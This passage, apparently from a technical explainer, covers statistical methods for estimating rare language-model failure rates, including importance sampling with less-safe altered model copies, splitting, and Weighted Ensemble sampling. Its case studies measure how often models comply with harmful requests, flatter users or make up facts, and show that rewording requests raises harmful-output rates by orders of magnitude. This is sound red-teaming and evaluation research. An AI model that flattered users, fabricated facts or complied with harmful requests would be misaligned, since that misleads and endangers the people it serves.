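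*Robust portfolio techniques for mitigating the fragility of CVaR minimization* (Gotoh, Shinozaki and Takeda, 2013) traces this fragility to the small share of the sample that determines the estimate. The investor in these simulations had only four free choices, since the weights on the five indices must add up to one. A developer tuning a language model usually has many more. Caccioli and co-authors calculated how much data an investor would need for a given accuracy, and found that the amount was unrealistically large for any reasonable number of assets.

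### Fixing the failures that a test finds

Developers also choose a model on its own test data when they fix the failures a test finds and then rerun the same test. Suppose a model has 1,000 separate failure modes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per prompt, so its total failure rate is 0.1%. A test of 100,000 prompts has a 9.5% chance of triggering any given mode, so it finds about 95. The developer fixes all 95 without causing new failures.

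A retest on the same prompts now finds no failures, but about 905 failure modes remain, and the true rate has fallen only from 0.100% to about 0.090%. That is about thirty times the upper limit of 3/n, or 0.003%, that the developer would get by treating the retest as a fresh test. Halving the original rate by fixing the modes a test finds would take a test of about 693,000 prompts.

The first test already contains enough information to estimate the remaining rate. Let p_i be the probability of mode i. The chance that n tests all miss it is (1−p_i)^n, so the expected total probability of the unseen modes is

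Σ p_i (1−p_i)^n.

The chance that mode i appears exactly once is n p_i (1−p_i)^(n−1). If K₁ is the number of modes that appear exactly once, then

E[K₁]/n = Σ p_i (1−p_i)^(n−1),

which is the expected unseen probability after n−1 tests. For large n, one test more or less hardly matters, so K₁/n is a good estimate of the unseen probability. This is the *Good–Turing estimator*, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while working on German Enigma ciphers.

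The same result follows from leaving out one test at a time and checking whether it shows a failure mode that no other test shows, which happens exactly when that mode appears once in the full sample.

In the example, about 90 of the 95 modes appear exactly once. Dividing that count by 100,000 gives 0.090%, which matches the true rate after the repairs. The count has to come from the original test, because a retest on the same prompts has no failures left to count.

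We can also use the estimator to check whether repair has worked. If the same 0.1% failure rate came from ten modes of one in 10,000 each, the test would still find about 100 failures, but each mode would appear about ten times. Hardly any would appear only once, and fixing all ten would nearly eliminate the failures. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) assumes that language models are closer to this case, with a few recurring patterns accounting for most failures. It presents this as an empirical postulate and acknowledges that nobody has yet measured how the number of known patterns grows with sample size in a fixed application.

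The estimate depends on what counts as one mode. Two failures belong together only if the same fix removes both. If a developer groups failures too broadly, fewer modes appear exactly once and the estimate is too low. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) counts only "interesting" items, which here are failures. This restriction matters for language models because almost every long output is unique, so counting all distinct outputs would put the unseen share near 100%.

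In the example, random variation in the count gives the estimate a relative error of about 11%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a much weaker bound that holds for any distribution. With 100,000 tests and 95% confidence, that bound allows an error of 1.6 percentage points, about 18 times the estimate.

Good–Turing also assumes random, independent tests. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies software tests that use earlier results to choose the next inputs. The chance of finding a particular error then rises over time, which biases the estimate. Red-teaming that builds on earlier successes violates the assumption in the same way.

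### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen model on fresh prompts. Testing the best of the 20 checkpoints on another 1,000 prompts adds 5% to the 20,000 runs already made. If it has no failures on them, the limit of 0.3% applies without correction. Getting the same limit from the corrected formula would take about 1,000 more prompts for every checkpoint. But even a model that fails once in 1,000 uses, which is below that limit, has a 63% chance of failing at least once in the fresh test.

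Held-out estimates are also noisy. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the measured gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes better use of limited data by splitting it many times. In each split, one part sets weights for a fixed shortlist and the other part scores the weighted result. The method then averages the scores across splits.

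A fresh set loses its value once the developer acts on the results. Suppose a developer tries to fix the model after each failed test and tests it again with new prompts. If the failure rate stays at 3/n, the model has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. We can correct for this by allowing attempt k an error probability of 0.05/(k(k+1)), which keeps the total within 5% however many attempts there are. If the tenth attempt has no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 7.7/n.

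It can be safe to reuse the old prompts to test whether an update improves on the chosen model. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, point out that luck in the old model's score makes an update look worse. They prove that their test limits false approvals even on reused prompts, provided the developer fixed the update's training recipe before seeing the scores. With 256 new runs, reuse gives 256 comparisons instead of 128, because the old model doesn't have to be run again.

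This saving disappears for rare failures. If the old model had no failures on the reused prompts, an update can't fix any there, so those prompts can't provide evidence of improvement. Even if it causes no new failures, an update must fix at least five old ones to pass Chen and Li's test at the 5% level. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, finding five failures takes about 5,000 fresh prompts on average, even for a perfect update.

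Testers often check results as they arrive and stop when the numbers look good, which invalidates ordinary confidence intervals. *Anytime-valid* bounds hold at every sample size simultaneously, so a tester may stop at any point. With no failures in n = 1,000 trials, the bound in *SIEVE* (2025) puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 6.1/n, or 0.61%. The bound in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) shrinks only as 1/√n, and its limit for the same data is nine times as high.

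A tester who reports a limit only while no trial has failed doesn't need this correction. The limit 3/n can be wrong only if the first 3/p trials all pass, which happens at most 5% of the time however often the tester checks the results. But restarting the count after each failure breaks this guarantee. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses will eventually pass 3,000 trials in a row, after about 19,000 trials on average.

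Other remedies use the variation in the sample to estimate how much luck contributed to the winner's score. Xu and colleagues repeatedly draw a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark, rank the models again, and measure how far each new winner's score exceeds its score on the full set. They then scale this excess down to the full sample size. They tested the correction on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on half of the tasks and rescoring the leader on the other half. It reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) instead approximates the bias with a formula, which avoids solving the optimization problem again for each split of the data.

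Distributionally robust optimization affects which model is chosen as well as the score reported for it. It rates each candidate by its worst average loss over all distributions close to the sample, so candidates with more variable losses get a larger penalty. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) starts from the optimizer's curse. The user of the method has to decide how far from the sample the distributions can be, and too large a range favors overly cautious models.

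These methods give very different answers after 1,000 trials without a failure:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Fresh test of one model | at most 0.30% |
| Best of 20, corrected for 20 looks | at most 0.60% |
| Anytime-valid bound in *SIEVE* | at most 0.61% |
| Anytime-valid bound in *Chance-Constrained Inference* | at most 5.5% |
| Good–Turing estimate from failures | 0 |
| Resampling correction, if no candidate failed | 0 |
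| Robust penalty that only reweights the sample | 0 |

All the upper limits are still valid, but the zeros don't show that the model is safe. Resampling or reweighting a record without failures only gives more records without failures. Zhang and colleagues' repeated splits have the same problem, since every split scores zero and the confidence interval therefore has no width.

Good–Turing can still help if it is applied to a broader kind of event than failure. *STADS* (2018) applies it to new paths through a program. If every undiscovered bug lies on an undiscovered path, the chance of a new path is an upper limit on the chance of a new bug, even when testing has found no bugs. Doing the same for a language model would require categories of behavior in which every unseen failure belongs to an unseen category, but a rare harmful answer can easily fall into a category that the test has already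 covered.

A robust penalty can also allow for failures that the sample doesn't contain, by letting the worst case move a fraction ε of the probability to them. A model with no failures in the sample then gets a worst-case failure rate of ε, so the result depends entirely on the choice of ε. Setting ε to 3/n gives the same limit as a fresh test. Every candidate with no failures gets the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't help the developer choose between them.

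## Importance sampling: drawing from a model that fails more often

A test with no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, and halving that limit takes twice as many trials. *Importance sampling* gets more out of each trial by drawing from a different distribution, the *proposal*, in which failures are common, and then correcting for the change. For a language model, the proposal is usually an altered copy that fails more often than the original. (Researchers also use importance sampling to search for rare inputs to small transformers, and inside training.)

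### Reweighting the draws

Let P(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, and Q(x) the probability that the proposal does. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure probability p is the sum of P(x)h(x) over all outputs, and multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) gives

p = Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x).

The last sum is an average over draws from the proposal, so we can estimate it by drawing n outputs from the proposal, scoring each failure by its *importance weight* w(x) = P(x)/Q(x) and every other output as zero, and averaging the scores. A failure that is a thousand times as likely under the proposal as under the original model counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can.

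Language models suit this method because running both models over the same text gives both probabilities, and therefore the exact weight.

The variance of the estimate is

(E_Q[w²h] − p²)/n = (E_P[w h] − p²)/n,

where the subscript shows which distribution the average is over. With Q = P every weight is 1, and this becomes the familiar p(1−p)/n. To see what makes a proposal good, let s be the share of its draws that fail, and c the standard deviation of the weights among those failures divided by their mean. The squared relative error is then

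[(1 + c²)/s − 1]/n.

A proposal that fails often has a large s, but that helps little if the weights are very uneven. The best proposal is Q*(x) = P(x)h(x)/p, which is the original model restricted to its failures. Every draw from it fails and has weight p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. We can't use it directly, because computing its probabilities requires p, the number we want. But a good proposal approximates it by failing in the same ways as the original model and in similar proportions.

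### Four standard deviations out

Let Z be a standard normal variable and let Z > 4 be the failure, which has probability p = 3.2×10⁻⁵. Naive sampling needs about 3 million draws for a relative error of 10%. If we draw instead from a normal distribution centered at 4 with the same variance, half the draws are failures on average, and a draw x has weight w = e^(8−4x). Let h be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The average of w²h is then e¹⁶ P(Z > 8), or about 5.5p². The squared relative error is therefore about 4.5/n for n draws, so about 450 draws give the same 10% error.

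Importance sampling saves more draws as the failure gets rarer. For Z > 6, which has a probability of about one in a billion, naive sampling needs 100 billion draws, while a normal centered at 6 needs about 690. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, prove that the relative error of this kind of shifted proposal still grows slowly as events become rarer. They design proposals that also follow the shape of the boundary between failures and other outcomes, which stops this growth. The rarest event in one of their examples has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰³.

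### How the estimate can be half the truth

If Z < −4 also counts as a failure, the true rate is 6.3×10⁻⁵. A draw from the normal centered at 4 falls below −4 only about once in 1.6 quadrillion tries. With 450 draws, the estimate comes out near 3.2×10⁻⁵, half the true rate, and the relative error calculated from the draws is 10%. With 45,000 draws, the estimate is still half the true rate, but the calculated error falls to 1%.

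The estimator is unbiased even here. A draw below −4 would have a weight of at least 26 billion, and these almost impossible draws supply the missing half of the average. They also make the true variance so large that reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 10¹⁷ draws, compared with 1.6 million for naive sampling.

*Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* (Glasserman and Wang, 1997) shows that this can happen with proposals that follow standard theory. The usual approach is to find the most likely way for the rare event to happen and center the proposal there. In the paper's examples, the event can happen in more than one way, and the resulting estimators can do worse than naive sampling or even have infinite variance. A less likely way can inflate the variance even if it adds little to the failure probability. If the second kind of failure were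 Z < −4.5, ignoring it would make the estimate only 10% too low, but the true variance would still be enormous.

They recommend giving the neglected routes explicit weight in the proposal. If half the draws come from a normal centered at 4 and half from one centered at −4, about 450 draws are again enough for the two-sided problem. But this requires knowing that the other side exists. Li and colleagues note that in high dimensions it is hard to verify that a single most likely point dominates. For a language model, there is no list of all the ways it can fail, and a copy altered to fail in one way may rarely fail in another.

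Hesterberg (1995) proposed a more general safeguard, the *defensive mixture*, in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. A share δ of the draws comes from the original distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/δ, and the method never needs more than about 1/δ times as many draws as naive sampling. With δ = 0.1, the two-sided problem takes about 8 million draws instead of 10¹⁷. This limits the damage from a poorly chosen sampling distribution, but a small sample is still unlikely to reveal the problem. In a sample of 1,000, only about 100 draws come from the original distribution, and the chance that any of them lands below −4 is 0.3%.

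### How many draws are enough

The variance is a poor guide to the sample size, because very rare draws with huge weights can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. For a rare failure, the relevant divergence is

D = E[log(Q*(x)/Q(x))],

averaged over the original model's failures. They prove that about e^D draws are both necessary and sufficient for the estimated rate to be close to the true one in ratio, provided that the logarithm doesn't vary much around its average.

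By the theorem, an estimate from far fewer than e^D draws will probably be too low. Importance sampling therefore tends to understate failure rates in small samples, as naive counting does.

The proviso about the logarithm matters in the two-sided example. There D is 17.7, which gives an estimate of 47 million draws, but reaching the failures below −4 takes about 1.6 quadrillion. The logarithm is small for failures above 4 and very large for those below −4, so its average is far from its typical value on either side.

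The number of draws needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text, because the logarithm is a sum with one term per token. If the terms average 0.02, an output of 100 tokens has a D of 2 and needs about seven draws. An output of 1,000 tokens has a D of 20 and needs about 500 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar example with coin flips, where the target coin lands heads 70% of the time and the proposal coin 50%. The required sample is about 3,700 for 100 flips and, by the same formula, about 10³⁵ for 1,000.

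Length alone does not make importance sampling inefficient if the proposal matches the failures. Suppose the failure is getting at least 90 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin, which has a probability of 1.5×10⁻¹⁷. Sampling with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time estimates this probability to within 10% in about 510 draws. (The paper gives a figure of about 10²⁸ draws for this case, but it miscalculates the probability as about 10⁻⁴⁵.) An altered language model comes close to this ideal if it changes only the few tokens that decide whether the model refuses. If it also changes the style of every sentence, each token adds to D.

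### What the diagnostics can detect

In practice nobody knows D, so testers look for warning signs in the weights. The most common one is the *effective sample size*,

(Σw)²/Σw²,

which equals n if all the weights are equal and is close to 1 if a single weight dominates. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) connects it to another measure of mismatch, the χ²-divergence between target and proposal, and gives both sufficient and necessary sample sizes in terms of that divergence.

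The *Pareto k* statistic describes the tail of the weight distribution. To estimate it, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights only. The fitted shape parameter is k, which is called ξ in extreme value theory. From 1,000 draws, they would use the 95 largest weights. If k is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and the usual standard error is valid in large samples. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the variance is infinite, but estimates are still usable if we replace the largest weights with smoother values from the fitted distribution. Above 0.7, they found that estimates converge too slowly to be practical and the reported errors are unreliable. The documentation of *pareto smooth*, a software function for this method, gives a lower threshold for small samples.

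Variance can be infinite even with ordinary distributions. If the target and proposal are both exponential and the proposal has a third of the target's mean, k is 2/3. Vehtari and colleagues simulated such a case and found that the plain estimate still made big jumps after 100,000 draws.

These diagnostics can detect uneven weights among the draws a tester has, but not a region that the proposal never samples. If we use the same 450 draws from the normal centered at 4 to estimate both P(Z > 4) and P(|Z| > 4), the failures and their weights are the same for both. The estimates and all diagnostics are therefore the same too, although the second probability is twice the first. The diagnostics look acceptable for both estimates when we compute them from the failures alone, and poor for both when we compute them from all 450 weights, so neither version shows that only the first estimate is good.

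The average weight is another check on whether the proposal misses part of the target. If it misses nothing, the expected weight over all draws, failures or not, is exactly 1, so a sample average well below 1 suggests a gap. However, missing a region of rare failures barely changes the average, because the region has so little probability under the target. If it holds one output in 100,000, missing it lowers the expected weight by 0.00001, which is far too little to notice.

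Chatterjee and Diaconis are especially critical of the estimated variance. They prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will very probably be below that tolerance, however badly the proposal fits the target. The sample sizes in the proof are astronomically large, so the theorem mainly makes a conceptual point, but the estimated standard deviation was also misleadingly small in the example with 100 coin flips. They suggest instead using the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, which did detect the problem in that example. But they also construct a case where this fails. One outcome has about half of the target's probability, but the proposal reaches it only once in N draws. Until the proposal draws that outcome, all the weights are equal, so the largest weight's share doesn't reveal the problem.

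The only direct remedy is to use a different source of failures. A tester can run a second proposal that fails in other ways, or check whether failures reported by users would have been likely under the first proposal. Agreement between the two proposals doesn't rule out a kind of failure that both miss.

### Tuning a proposal

The *cross-entropy method* picks the proposal with the smallest divergence D from a given family. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's result, this also roughly minimizes the number of draws needed. Only the part of D that involves Q depends on the choice, so it is enough to maximize the average of log Q(x) over the original model's failures. Those failures are too rare to collect directly, so the method gets them from a pilot proposal and reweights them:

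1. Draw outputs from the pilot proposal and keep the failures.
2. Weight each failure by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the pilot.
3. Choose the member of the family with the highest weighted sum of log-probabilities for these failures.

For normal proposals with variance 1, the best center is the weighted mean of the failures. In the example with Z > 4, this is 4.23, which is practically as good as 4. If the pilot produces no failures, the usual solution is to proceed in stages, each time treating the worst tenth of the draws as failures and shifting the proposal toward them. This requires a graded loss, because a yes-or-no label doesn't show which harmless outputs came closest to failing.

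Tuning misses any failure region that the pilot misses. In the two-sided problem, a pilot centered at 4 again leads to a center of 4.23, because no draw lands on the other side. If the pilot did cover both sides, the failures would average zero, so the best single normal would be centered at 0, which is naive sampling. Tuning can find a proposal with two humps only if the family contains one.

Li and colleagues compared six samplers, one of them tuned by cross-entropy, on the same simulated rare event. The tuned sampler's relative error stayed roughly constant as the event became rarer. Occasional runs had much larger errors, though, so they plotted the median of 20 runs.

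### Harmful outputs from five language models

Angell and colleagues applied these methods to language models in work presented at the 2026 ICML conference. Their starting point was the repeated sampling of 313 harmful requests described earlier. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful output for all five models:

| Model | One greedy output | 10,000 sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|
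| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models can depend on the number of samples. With few samples per request, the larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples it gave them to more.

Sampling 10,000 outputs for every request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers drew from an altered copy of each model that gives harmful answers more often. A few settings control how far the copy departs from the original. Stronger alterations produce more failures but also more uneven importance weights. The researchers chose the settings by the cross-entropy method on 10% of the requests, then used the same copy for all requests. In a test with 500 draws per request, the tuned copy gave more accurate estimates for every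 model than copies altered to various fixed degrees.

In the paper's main result, importance sampling matched the 10,000-sample estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. With naive sampling, 500 draws would have only a 5% chance of including a failure at that rate.

The saving also appeared on requests that aren't harmful in themselves. The researchers asked two models 20 leading questions for each of two behaviors, flattering the user and making up facts, and measured how often the models did each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest where the behavior was rarest.

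The accuracy of the estimates near 10⁻⁴ is harder to judge because the reference values there are unreliable. At a true rate of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 samples contain one failure on average, so the reference has a relative error of about 100%. The comparison also excludes requests whose reference is zero. Among requests with a true rate of 10⁻⁵, the few that remain have references averaging ten times the true rate, so an estimate that matched the reference would be too high.

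The size of the advantage over naive sampling also depends on the floor applied to small estimates. The comparison averages the log ratio of estimate to reference, and it replaces any estimate below 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻⁶. If naive sampling finds no failures and the reference is 10⁻⁴, this counts as a hundredfold error. With a floor of 10⁻⁵, it would count as a tenfold error. The evidence is strongest for rates of about one in 1,000 and above, where the reference is based on ten or more failures.

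Nobody has directly checked the estimates below 10⁻⁴. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5×10⁻¹², and confirming it would take trillions of naive samples. The true rate could be far higher if Phi-4 sometimes answers harmfully in a way that its altered copy almost never does, because samples from the copy would probably miss those answers and the estimate could still come out this low.

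### New wordings and unseen requests

Importance sampling reduced the computation needed for each estimate, which made it practical to run the rewording experiment described earlier, with 25 rewrites of each of 309 requests. As with the question about xenophobic attitudes, rewording the question about gender shifted its risk by several orders of magnitude, from 5×10⁻¹² to 0.0015 for Phi-4 and from 1.4×10⁻⁷ to 0.0014 for Llama-3.1-8B.

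To check the estimates by naive sampling, the researchers took 100 of the requests and drew 100 outputs from each unaltered model for both the original wording and the rewrite with the highest estimate. Switching from the original wording to the rewrite raised the share of requests with at least one harmful output from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The estimates were therefore good enough to find dangerous wordings, even if they were inaccurate as rates.

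They then used the 7,725 rewrites to test a forecast. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

They estimated F from a random 30% of the rewrites, and the forecasts agreed well with the remaining 70%. This was an easy test in some respects. Nearly every request had rewrites in both groups, so the forecast covered new wordings of familiar requests rather than new requests. Both groups also used the same estimator, so failures that the altered copies missed would be missing from both. The forecast uses the observed F without fitting a tail, so it assigns zero probability to prompts riskier than the riskiest one in the first group.

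The method requires access to the model's weights, which limits it mostly to developers and open models. It estimates how often the judge flags an output, so the judge's false alarms still count as failures. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning first. They show how to extend the formula to reasoning models and to conversations, but in theory this should be difficult, because every token of reasoning affects the importance weight even if the judge reads only the answer, and in a conversation the importance weights from all the turns multiply.

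### Extrapolating along a path between two models

When the altered copy differs too much from the original, intermediate models can help. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) estimate the failure rate by following a trend across such models, a method they call *logit path extrapolation*. They create each intermediate model by blending, at each token, the scores that the original and a less safe variant give to the possible next tokens. The blending weight β is 0 for the variant and 1 for the original.

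For each prompt, they start near the original model and move toward the variant in steps of 0.05, drawing ten outputs at each step, until at least half of the outputs comply with the harmful request. They then move back toward the original, drawing 13 to 100 outputs per step, until a step produces no failures. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate as a function of β and extend it to β = 1.

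The test used Qwen 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model, and harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Pernice and Aranguri selected requests with which the model never complied in 100 attempts. They then measured how well each method distinguished requests with at least one failure in 100,000 attempts from those with none. Logit path extrapolation matched naive sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs. It also beat importance sampling, although Pernice and Aranguri sampled directly from the less safe variant and did not tune the proposal as Angell and colleagues did.

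The score in this test was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen request from the riskier group gets a higher estimate than one from the safer group. AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so a method that multiplied every true rate by 100 would still get a perfect score. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to ranking requests by risk, not to measuring the risk.

The accuracy of the rates depends on the line being straight, which Pernice and Aranguri present as an observation that may not hold elsewhere. It doesn't hold for the normal distributions used above. Suppose the original is centered at 0, the variant is centered at 4, and a failure is Z > 4. Blending the two gives a normal centered at 4(1−β). A line fitted to the ten steps from β = 0.05 to β = 0.5, where failure rates fall from 42% to 2%, predicts a rate of about 1.1×10⁻³ for the original. The true rate is 3.2×10⁻⁵,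 so the prediction is 34 times too high. Predictions made this way for several failure thresholds would still rank them correctly.

Extrapolation can also miss failures that the variant rarely produces. A reader's comment on the post describes a model that calls users "buffoon" once in 100,000 replies and "numbskull" once in a million, while its less safe variant often says "numbskull" and almost never "buffoon". Blending in more of the variant makes only "numbskull" more common, so extrapolation gives an insult rate of one in a million, when the true rate is eleven in a million.

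## Using partial outputs and internal activations

Importance sampling and extrapolation depend on a second model that fails more often, while *splitting* draws only from the original model. It repeatedly copies the samples that have come closest to failing and discards the others, until failures become common.

Suppose that a score S measures how close a sample is to failing, and that a failure is a score of at least L. With intermediate levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L, the failure probability is a product of larger ones:

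p = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₃ | S ≥ L₂) × …

A probability of one in a million is about 20 factors of one half, and each of those is easy to estimate. *Adaptive* splitting chooses the levels along the way:

1. Draw 1,000 samples and set the first level at their median score.
2. Discard the 500 samples below the level and replace them with copies of the survivors.
3. Change the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a score below the level, so that they become new draws instead of duplicates.
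4. Repeat with the new median until it reaches L. Multiply together one half for each completed round and the share of samples that fail in the last one.

Each factor of one half has a relative error of 3.2% (the square root of 1/1,000), so twenty of them together have an error of about 14%. Discarding only the lowest sample each time reduces this to about 12%, because the relative variance with N samples is then about ln(1/p)/N, or 13.8/1,000 here. This version replaces about 13,800 samples, while naive sampling would need about 72 million draws for the same accuracy. The advantage grows as failures get rarer. Going from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the relative variance of splitting, but it multiplies the number of draws naive sampling needs by a million.

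These figures assume that every changed copy is an independent draw from the distribution above the level. In practice a copy resembles its parent, so 1,000 samples contain less information than 1,000 independent draws would.

The RARETRAP method, from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), applies adaptive splitting to models that a tester can query but not inspect. The paper defines the failure probability separately from the algorithm, so a tester can replace the splitting step with another estimator.

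### A score that rises before the failure

Splitting, like tuning a proposal in stages, needs a graded score that measures progress toward a failure before one occurs. A yes-or-no loss has no level between 0 and 1, so the first factor is p itself.

The score also has to rise as a sample approaches any kind of failure. In the two-sided problem from the previous section (a normal draw above 4 or below −4), using the draw itself as the score discards nearly all the negative draws in the first round, and the estimate is again half the true rate. Scoring by distance from zero would avoid this.

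Because language models write one token at a time, a tester can copy a half-written answer and let the model finish each copy separately. The copies diverge on their own, so the tester doesn't need to alter them.

### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use this property. They adapted a method that researchers introduced in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind. It keeps N partial outputs, each with a weight that starts at 1/N, and repeats four steps at a series of checkpoints:

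1. Extend every partial output to the next checkpoint by ordinary sampling from the model.
2. Group the partial outputs by how likely they seem to end in failure.
3. Give each group a number of places, which add up to N, and fill them by drawing from the group's members with probabilities proportional to their weights.
4. Divide the group's total weight equally among its new members.

The estimate is the total weight of the finished outputs that fail.

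Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request 1% of the time, and 1% of those answers end up harmful. Refusals are never harmful, so the failure rate is one in 10,000. Out of 1,000 partial outputs, about 10 start to comply. If those 10 get 500 continuations in total instead of one each, and the refusals get the other 500, about five of the compliant continuations end up harmful. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/500, so the estimate is about 0.0001. Its relative error is about 56%, compared with 316% for 1,000 naive samples. Naive sampling would need about 32,000 outputs to match that error.

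The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups. To see why, let ψ be the probability that the model will continue a given partial output into a failure, and consider the sum of weight × ψ over all partial outputs. At the start every output is empty, so ψ equals p and the sum is p. Extending the outputs leaves the sum unchanged on average, because ψ is the average of its own values one checkpoint later. Resampling leaves it unchanged too. In a group with total weight W and m places, each place carries weight W/m and goes to member i with probability w_i/W, so the group's expected contribution is

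m × (W/m) × Σ (w_i/W) ψ_i = Σ w_i ψ_i,

which is what it was before. At the end, ψ is 1 for failures and 0 for everything else, so the sum is the estimate. The argument only requires that every occupied group keeps at least one place.

The grouping does affect the variance. For large N, each group's contribution is proportional to its squared probability divided by its share of the places, multiplied by a measure of how much ψ varies within the group and over the next extension. The variance is therefore lower when the partial outputs in each group have similar chances of leading to a failure. If the failures in the example came from openings that look like refusals, the 500 places given to compliant openings would be wasted, and the estimate would have about twice the variance of one from naive sampling.

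Liu and colleagues group early fragments by the model's internal activations, using a standard clustering algorithm, because the text may not yet contain any sign of what follows for the judge to score. At a later checkpoint, they switch to grouping by the judge's score on the partial text. This method requires access to the model's internals but no extra training.

### Steering the model with a learned prediction

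*Twisted sequential Monte Carlo* uses ψ to change which tokens the model samples. If we knew ψ exactly, we could multiply the probability of each possible next token by the ψ of the resulting text and rescale. Every output would then be a failure, and each failure would be as common relative to the others as it is under the original model. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains an approximation to ψ, called a *twist*, and corrects for its errors with importance weights and resampling.

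The twist has to be learned, but rare failures provide few examples to learn from. *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) reports that learning becomes difficult when the target outputs are unlikely under the original model. In August 2026, Liu and three of the same co-authors proposed a version with several levels. Their Weighted Ensemble method avoids the problem by not learning a proposal.

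### Toxic stories and harmful requests

Liu and colleagues compared Weighted Ensemble sampling with twisted sampling and with the altered copies of Angell and colleagues. In one test, TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, continued a story about a girl who finds a cabinet, and a classifier flagged toxic continuations. About 1.05 million naive samples gave a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. Each method then had 14,336 samples per run and 40 runs. The table gives rates per 100,000, and its first row is calculated from the reference rate:

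| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that estimated zero | Naive samples that one sample was worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sampling | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |
| Twisted sampling | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 0.47 |
| Altered copy | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.62 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Weighted Ensemble, judge's score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
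| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

(The paper gives the last column only for its own method. The other values follow from the same formula.)

The differences between each average and the reference, which the paper emphasizes, are mostly noise. Even for the best method, the average of 40 runs has a standard error of about 25%, and the reference contains only 13 failures. The spread between runs is more informative. By this measure, one sample from the best version was worth about two naive samples, and both rival methods did worse than naive sampling. Two other versions that used activations scored 2.02 and 1.01, so the gain depends on which layer supplies the activations. All the methods except the one with random groups did much better than naive sampling at avoiding estimates of zero.

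The second test used harmful requests from StrongREJECT and 1,024 samples per run. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average estimates over five runs were as follows, in percent:

| Category | Reference | Twisted sampling | Altered copy | Weighted Ensemble | Expected spread of naive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59 | 1.18 | 1.79 | 2.23 ± 0.52 | ± 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79 | 0.79 | 2.13 | 3.19 ± 0.76 | ± 0.60 |
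| Illegal goods | 0.25 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | ± 0.16 |

Weighted Ensemble sampling came closest to the reference in every category. But these failures are not rare, and the last column, calculated from the reference rates, shows that naive sampling would have been about as precise for the first two categories. The method had a clear advantage only for illegal goods, and five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

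Weighted Ensemble also has an advantage when the definition of a failure changes. In another toxic-story test, the researchers generated samples for one threshold of toxicity and then reused them for lower thresholds. At the lowest threshold, the true rate was 28.9 per 100,000. The versions of Weighted Ensemble that switched from activations to the score averaged within about 2% of this, while twisted sampling and the altered copy gave 11.3 and 12.1 per 100,000. Those two methods had concentrated their samples on the original kind of failure, so they had drawn few of the milder ones. Weighted Ensemble samples come from the original model and remain valid for any definition, although a new kind of failure may be hard to detect if the openings that lead to it fell into a group with few places.

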